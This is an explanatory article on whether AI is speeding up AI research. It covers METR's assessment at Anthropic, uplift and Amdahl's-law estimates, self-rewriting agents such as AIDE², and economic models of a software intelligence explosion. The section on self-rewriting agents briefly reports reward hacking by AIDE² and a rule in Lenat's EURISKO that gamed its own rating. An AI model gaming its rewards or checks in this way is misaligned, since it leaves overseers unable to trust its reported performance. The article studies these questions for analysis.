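Models do less well on METR's tests of judgment. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

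Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to METR.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness, which gives the model tools, stores its notes and determines what text it receives at each step. Changing the harness is much cheaper than training a new model. Most experiments in self-revision therefore leave the model unchanged and let the agent rewrite its harness.

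For example, Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes how the developers of AIDE², a research agent that works on machine-learning problems, set it to improve its own program in a loop. The agent studies its code, makes a change that might make it a better researcher, and tries the new version on AI research tasks. A hidden evaluation determines whether to keep the change. If the change is kept, the new version carries out the next round.

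AIDE² ran this loop for eight days without human help and found seven successive improvements to how it searched for solutions, what it kept in memory and how it managed the text the model could see. The developers then tested the final version on four benchmarks that had played no part in the process, including one on weather prediction. It matched or beat a research agent that engineers had built and tuned by hand. It also cheated less on another set of unfamiliar tasks, where its rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent, although nobody had selected for that. These results suggest that AIDE² became better at research in general, not just at the tasks it practiced on.

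The hidden evaluation helps limit reward hacking, an old problem in programs that revise themselves. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could write and revise its own rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful.

The most important test for recursive self-improvement is whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement, and AIDE² has not passed it. It made seven improvements in a row, but the original version might have found all seven if it had kept going. A fair test would give the original and final versions the same agent to improve and the same computing budget, then compare how far each one got. If the final version did no better, AIDE² would have become better at research but not at improving research agents, and there would be no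 reason to expect its progress to speed up.

Other systems have gone further in particular directions:

- ELITE, a coding agent, combines the useful parts of several revised versions of itself instead of running each one on a full set of tasks to find a winner. It raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. Two rival systems scored slightly higher but took about three and nine times as long.
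- Self-Rewriting lets a model edit its own weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model with 27 billion of them gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar math problems and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

Verification is the main cost in many of these loops. In one study that Huxiu cites, it accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the total, so Amdahl's law applies here too.

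In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) found that systems can keep useful changes and that a few have become better at producing later ones in limited settings. None has shown improvement that reliably accelerates, and it is unclear whether the obstacle is the self-improvement loop itself or the narrow harnesses and tasks researchers have tried so far.

### Will research judgment come with scale?

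Anthropic thinks that research judgment, or "research taste", may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. Earlier models couldn't explain why a joke was funny or solve linguistic riddles, but later ones could. On this view, judgment should keep improving as companies train larger models on more data, and the results of the next-step test are an early sign of that improvement.

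Clark argues that AI could automate much of its own development even without great judgment. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's frontier models), come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at much of this. Clark concedes that progress would be slower without original ideas. The argument also depends on someone being able to tell which of thousands of small experiments justify a large training run, which takes judgment.

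People who doubt that scale will be enough point to how models learn. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that more data and computing power might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, the field would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers such a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

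That reply is weaker than it seems, because the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The results so far fit a middle position, in which AI's judgment improves but lags well behind its execution.

How well AI can learn research judgment depends largely on whether companies can find data to train it on. Small decisions look promising, because the record of a finished session shows which steps led to progress. Anthropic used such records for its next-step test. Large decisions are harder, because a company may set its research direction only a few times a year, while its researchers choose a next step thousands of times a day. The company also rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen a different direction.

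## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. The best evidence is METR's outside assessment of the company, which supports the speedup more strongly than it supports AI as the cause. Counts of code and agent hours can't establish either one, because a person can produce far more code without getting much more research done.

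### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Researchers also read, discuss ideas, wait for experiments and try to make sense of the results. Amdahl's law gives the limit that this other work puts on the gain from faster coding:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that people used to spend on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Take a project of 100 hours, half of them coding. If coding becomes 8 times faster, its 50 hours shrink to 6.25, while the other 50 stay the same. The project now takes 56.25 hours, so it goes 1.78 times faster. The result depends heavily on how much of the work was coding in the first place:

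| Share of research time spent coding | Overall speedup if coding is 8 times faster | Overall speedup if coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |

A team that spent a quarter of its time coding has already gained almost all it can from faster coding. To go much faster, it would need AI to help with the other three-quarters of its work.

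The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. But when code gets easier to write, people write more of it. A researcher who used to test one version of an idea might now test five, and the extra tests have some value, though probably less than the first. Anthropic's eightfold figure also measures how much code each person merges in a day, not how long a given piece of code takes to write. An engineer could merge eight times as much code by writing it four times faster and spending twice as many hours on it.

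### From lines of code to research output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what eight times the code means for research. In the simplest version, output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half and cautiously assumed that AI gives no help with the other work. If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of √8, or 2.83, which is the researcher's uplift. Kwa is very unsure about β, and the uplift depends a good deal on it. The same formula gives 1.7 if coding took a quarter of the time and 5.3 if it took 80 percent.

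The estimate depends much less on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it mostly can't, researchers would use the time AI saves them to do more of the other work. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, because a researcher can run many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one, researchers would spend most of their day coding. AI would then need to make coding only about 5 times faster, and the uplift would be 2.91.

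In the extreme case where extra code is worthless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would at most double their code output. Anthropic's staff increased theirs by far more than that, so either they found uses for the extra code or much of it has little value.

Kwa tested the second possibility in several ways. AI probably speeds up routine coding more than work on the code that a large training run depends on. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote on average between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central guess is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would lower the uplift to about 2.

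But wordy code can't explain all the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5, so its code would have had to become much wordier to explain the rise to 8.

It is harder to know how much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have built web pages for watching their agents work and redone all of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, though others at METR disagree. If AI's code were 50% longer than a person's, and half of the code left after adjusting for length were barely useful, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the formula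 would give an uplift of only 1.6.

### What developers report

Anthropic's researchers think their gains are larger. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their median estimate rose from 2 times in February 2026 to about 4 times in March. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that some staff were informally reporting about 12 times by the fall.

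Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Meetings and thinking would have to go four times faster too. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considers a fourfold uplift very unlikely, and Todd reports that Greenblatt's estimate was about 1.6.

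There is good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2025) randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR also gave an AI agent a few similar tasks, and its code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed a person's review.

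Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. Kwa mentions that METR later found it could not run such a trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. That unwillingness suggests that AI now helps them, but it also prevents researchers from using the best method to measure how much.

METR (2026) instead surveyed people about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported change was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but may have needed only one of them. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time the trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different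 work, but the contrast is a reason to treat the newer answers as upper estimates.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) noted a sharp rise in the rate at which people were finding software security flaws, but no dramatic rise in the discovery of optimizations. AI companies may well keep their best optimizations to themselves, so the lack of a dramatic rise in the public record is only weak evidence about research inside them.

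### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for uplift would not give the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt has suggested this rough formula for software progress, the gains that come from better algorithms, data and training methods:

rate of software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would speed up software progress by a factor of only 1.77. To double it, they would need to get about 3.5 times as much done. This explains how Kwa could estimate a large uplift in researchers' output even though Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

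The exponents are a guess, and small changes in them matter. A more direct approach is to skip the researchers and measure the models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this with a team inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, roughly equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. METR did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic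 supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI created the index because no single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. An easy test can't separate today's models, which all score near 100 percent, and a hard one can't separate older models, which all score near zero. The index joins many tests into one scale by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

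expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's index drew on 37 benchmarks. Anthropic's version, called AECI, uses the company's own set, which Todd guesses has more coding and agent tasks and less advanced math.

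Ability on this scale has tended to rise in a straight line, so METR could look for a change in the slope. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| METR's analysis | Recent growth as a multiple of earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from AECI | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
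| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A speedup factor of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in the last year, while a factor of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. A doubling caused by AI would cross one of the warning thresholds in Anthropic's own safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that this had already happened.

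The unreleased models have a large effect on the result, raising Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was much the same before and after it. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they have to trust the scores.

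The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that progress has doubled. Bot Mutiny summarizes two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would make Anthropic look worse than it should in a shared comparison. Only the first explanation would undermine the 1.9 figure.

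### Did more computing power do it?

Developers can improve a model by using better training methods or more computing power. Anthropic's training compute was already growing in the earlier period, so it could explain a steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR had the company's figures for training compute and is confident that a faster increase was not the cause.

This weakens an explanation that several people favored in the spring, that Anthropic had trained a much larger model than usual. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign of its size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model, suggested something similar and said that such a jump might be temporary. If Anthropic had simply used several years' growth in compute at once, its later models should have fallen back toward the old trend.

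A one-time jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

The stronger objection concerns research compute, which is used for the many experiments that come before the final model, rather than training compute, which is used to produce it. When AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more research compute so that they can test their new ideas without waiting. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

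Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would go twice as fast if AI doubled what researchers could do and Anthropic doubled its research compute to match. The extra labor alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast, so less than half of the added speed would come directly from AI.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI was also indirectly responsible for the part of the speedup that came from that compute. But the distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of extra compute matters a lot for predicting what happens next, because a company can copy an agent as often as it likes but has to pay for chips and wait for them.

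### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the share is 80 percent, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. If the true acceleration were only 1.4 times, the same share would mean that AI had raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old one.

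METR's public reasons include that training compute did not grow faster and that the staff's use of AI rose steeply. METR thinks other factors probably helped to raise the pace in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason it remains high. Anthropic redacted METR's more specific reasons, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The code figures support the distinction between the start of the speedup and its continuation. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's staff were merging 2.5 times as much code as before. Kwa's formula converts this to an uplift of about 1.6, and Greenblatt's converts that uplift to software progress about 1.3 times faster. That gain is too small to explain the near-doubling of the pace, so something else must have contributed in those months.

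But the timing also creates a problem for METR's attribution. If other causes raised the pace in late 2025 and AI then added more and more, the line should have kept getting steeper. It would have stayed roughly straight only if the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. The line may instead be curving upward, with too few models to show it. dprkay suspects this and guesses progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

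Some Anthropic employees credited factors other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes pointed to hiring. One of them ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. METR also reports from the interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

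Cotra has calculated how much faster researchers would have to be if AI had doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of it, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software used to supply two-thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

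A shortage of research compute then holds the researchers back. If labor and research compute matter equally, the uplift to labor must be the square of the gain in software progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, keeping up the faster pace also takes more and more work. Cotra guesses an uplift of about 10 times for the fall of 2026.

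This is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring, although it would fit the informal reports of 12 times. Uplift may have grown very quickly over the summer as better models arrived. Kwa also left out AI's help with work other than coding. Making that work 1.3 times faster would raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22, but it is hard to close the whole gap this way. Either Anthropic's researchers have become several times more productive in a few months, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Extra research compute, as in Tadepalli's account, would lower the uplift needed to explain the acceleration.

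### Did Anthropic just catch up with OpenAI?

A rival explanation is based on a similar, earlier acceleration in OpenAI's models. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, seemingly because of these models.

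*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of short comments, separates that trend by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading edge of the field should now be moving at about four times its original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic may therefore have got the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year or so after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it.

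This would explain why the other developers' models bring METR's estimate down to 1.4, and it fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for the months since, because METR saw the company's internal data, including separate figures for reinforcement learning, and concluded that AI was the main reason for the current speed. But a better training method can raise the pace for a long time, and outsiders can't check whether those data rule out a late gain from reasoning training.

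A similar assessment at OpenAI would help to settle the question. OpenAI already had its gain from reasoning models, so those models would be unlikely to explain a second acceleration while agents were taking over much of its researchers' work. If OpenAI's pace stayed steady despite the agents, METR's attribution would look much weaker.

### What the index can miss

Anthropic could raise its AECI scores by training models on tasks similar to those in the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that the company tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's. This would produce a false acceleration only if the tuning had increased over time, because a constant amount would raise old and new scores alike. Such an increase could happen without any intent to mislead, if the company's benchmarks measure what it wants its models to do and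 it has become better at training for that.

The tests are also becoming too easy. When scores approach 100 percent, large differences in the index's estimates of ability depend on very few questions. In the formula above, a rise from 98 to 99 percent implies the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. On a test of 200 questions, a rise from 98 to 99 percent is only two more correct answers, and a few errors in the answer key could hide or create that difference.

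METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where a computer or an answer key can check whether the model succeeded. It considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. This limit is serious because models have done worst at research judgment. A company's models could start improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but no faster than before at choosing research directions. Coding agents are also likely to help most with training that needs automatic scoring, since they can write the tasks and the scoring programs in bulk.

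Anthropic may not be typical, either. It specializes in coding, its researchers get its best models first, and it started the period behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. It also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's result doesn't simply serve the company's interests, because a faster pace draws attention from regulators as well as investors.

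The finding surprised Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team, which had not expected a substantial one either, according to Mowshowitz. Because they did not expect a large speedup, they are somewhat less likely to have read one into noisy data.

### Is anything holding the pace back?

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year, and no sign of strongly diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the details. A year is also a short time to notice that ideas are getting harder to find.

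The result is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, which holds that progress can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. On that view, AI that speeds up researchers should make little difference while computing power grows at its old rate. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a labor-driven doubling in the pace of progress rules this view out, but leaves open the possibility that a shortage of compute will slow progress later, when AI speeds up researchers more.

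Davidson's argument assumes that only labor accelerated. If Anthropic's research compute also grew faster than before, which Tadepalli thinks is likely, the company has not yet shown how much its researchers can speed up without more chips.

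## Could faster research keep accelerating itself?

Faster research might keep accelerating itself, but nobody has measured the key quantities well enough to say. Acceleration can sustain itself only if better AI adds to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Most estimates put AI near that threshold, with central values somewhat above it. But they mostly leave out the chips that experiments need, and a shortage could change the answer.

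### One-time and self-sustaining speedups

Suppose a company gives its researchers an agent that doubles their output but never gets better. The company's models will improve twice as fast, but the pace won't rise again. If the researchers use their extra output to build a better agent, the pace can rise a second time, and then a third. Anthropic's roughly doubled pace could come from either process, since both begin with a speedup.

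Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement might need more extra work than the improved agents could supply.

### A model of the feedback loop

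Economists often describe technological progress with a formula that Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to get the same result.
- g is the rate at which A grows.
- R is research effort, from people and AI together.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes A grow about 1.4 times as fast. A value below 1 makes sense if researchers often duplicate each other's work.
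- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has doubled, the same effort produces only 71 percent of the earlier growth rate.

While people do the research, R grows only when the company hires more of them. Once AI does all of it, R depends on A. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so research effort doubles too. The company could also use the gain to train a more capable model instead of running more agents. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds just as much effort, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. With computing power fixed, research effort is then R = kA, where k is a constant, and the formula becomes:

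g = (kA)^λ × A^(−β) = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r = λ/β, determine whether growth speeds up as A rises. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

For example, suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which gives these totals:

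| λ | r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | 84 months | 251 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or two, since the second doubling takes between 5.6 and 6.4 months in all of them. By the twentieth doubling, the difference between an r of 1.2 and an r of 0.8 has grown to more than fifteen years.

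The acceleration can't continue forever. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden included that distance in a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that a software-driven explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

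### The jump at the start

The size of the research workforce when full automation arrives can matter as much as r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a researcher a day, so that capacity would equal some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

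Suppose automation raised research effort a thousandfold in the slowing case above, where λ is 0.4. Software efficiency would immediately grow 16 times as fast. The first doubling would take less than twelve days instead of six months, and ten doublings would take a little over five months, even though each took longer than the last. This would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but not by the stricter one, which requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the last. A value of r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out months of very fast progress, unless a lack of chips prevents the initial jump.

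The jump might also come in stages, because people will probably keep doing some tasks for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes cheaper AI, which lets a company put more agents on tasks they can already do, from more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still do a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from cheaper agents, but an agent that can do half of that tenth roughly doubles the maximum speed.

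### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from historical evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems can handle AI research by themselves. The same year, Epoch AI published estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values lay between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90 percent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1.

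Averaged across the subfields, the central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues calculated that, with these values, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent trends. If r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but the figure should be below 2 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Companies probably bought many more chips as they hired, so gains from the chips were counted as gains from the researchers. Chan and colleagues agree that this problem would make r look too high. λ also matters separately from r, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference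 between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged, but it would take about 32 months for progress to become ten times as fast.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better post-training and better tools for agents. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighboring fields.

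### How fast is software improving?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more simply. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If each triples every year, r is 1.

Measuring growth in software efficiency is the hard part. Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Nobody observes this directly, so researchers usually attribute to software whatever improvement in models extra training compute can't explain. The resulting estimates vary widely. The table lists those that Cunningham and colleagues collected, plus the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues used. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes research effort triples every year.

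| What the estimate covers | Growth in software efficiency per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 20 months | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, another method | 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.0 |
| All of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency, recent trend | 6.3 times | 4.5 months | 1.7 |
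| All of training, newest estimate | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pre-training, while much of the recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows it. But even estimates for the whole of training range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which is wide enough to move r from barely above 1 to more than 2.

The growth in research effort is uncertain too. Each year, staff numbers at frontier companies have grown by a factor of two to three, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. The agents' contribution is the least certain part. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r must be lower than the table implies. The table's values of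 r also count chips as part of the effort, so the r for researchers alone, which is what matters when computing power is fixed, would be even lower.

### Is AI already past the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how much each new model would have to help its makers for acceleration to sustain itself today, before research is fully automated. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a one-point gain takes roughly 15 percent more software efficiency. If r is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as software efficiency just to keep the pace steady. A model that scores one point higher than the last, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive.

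The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when Anthropic launched its coding agent and AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Even if AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen by only about 9 percent per point. Kwa's lower estimate of 2.5 times implies about 6 percent per point.

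But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has probably grown in that time. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the next six raised the figure to four times. Each of those six points would have added about 18 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. The newest estimate of software progress implies an r of 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so even the 9 percent average would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that it could do so in the near future. Their conclusion that it isn't happening yet depends heavily on r being near 1.

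### Can researchers do without more chips?

So far the calculations have mostly assumed that research only needs enough agents, but experiments also need chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher could run a thousandth as many experiments. Agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

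How much this matters depends on how well more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If researchers and chips are good substitutes, a company that is short of chips can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. If they are poor substitutes, extra researchers have to wait for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of chips relative to salaries leads a company to use about 2 percent more chips per researcher.

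A standard formula, with researchers L and chips C equally important at the start, is:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If a company gets 100 times as much research labor and no more chips, the formula gives very different gains:

| σ | How well researchers can replace chips | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Well | 30 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2 times |
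| Near 0 | Not at all | None |

When σ is below 1, adding labor can't raise output past a certain ceiling. If σ is 0.5, for example, even infinitely many researchers would only double the output. Greenblatt's formula for software progress assumes a σ of exactly 1, so output has no ceiling, though extra labor has less and less effect.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies' research labor, wages and computing power. Using their main model, they found that researchers and chips are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. They estimated σ to be near zero when they applied an alternative model to the same data.

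The models differ in how they count research compute. Suppose chips get cheaper relative to salaries, and a company goes from 10 chips per researcher to 40. If compute is measured in chips, the company bought more of the cheaper input, which suggests that chips and researchers can replace each other. But experiments may be informative only if they are close to the size of a frontier training run. If frontier runs have also become four times as large, the 40 chips can run only as many useful experiments as the 10 did before. Measured in useful experiments, compute per researcher hasn't changed despite the cheaper chips, as we would expect if σ is near zero.

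More data of the same kind may not settle this, because companies' research compute and their largest training runs grew together. Whitfill and Wu therefore planned randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and computing power, with agents supplying the labor to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

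### Smaller experiments and better-used chips

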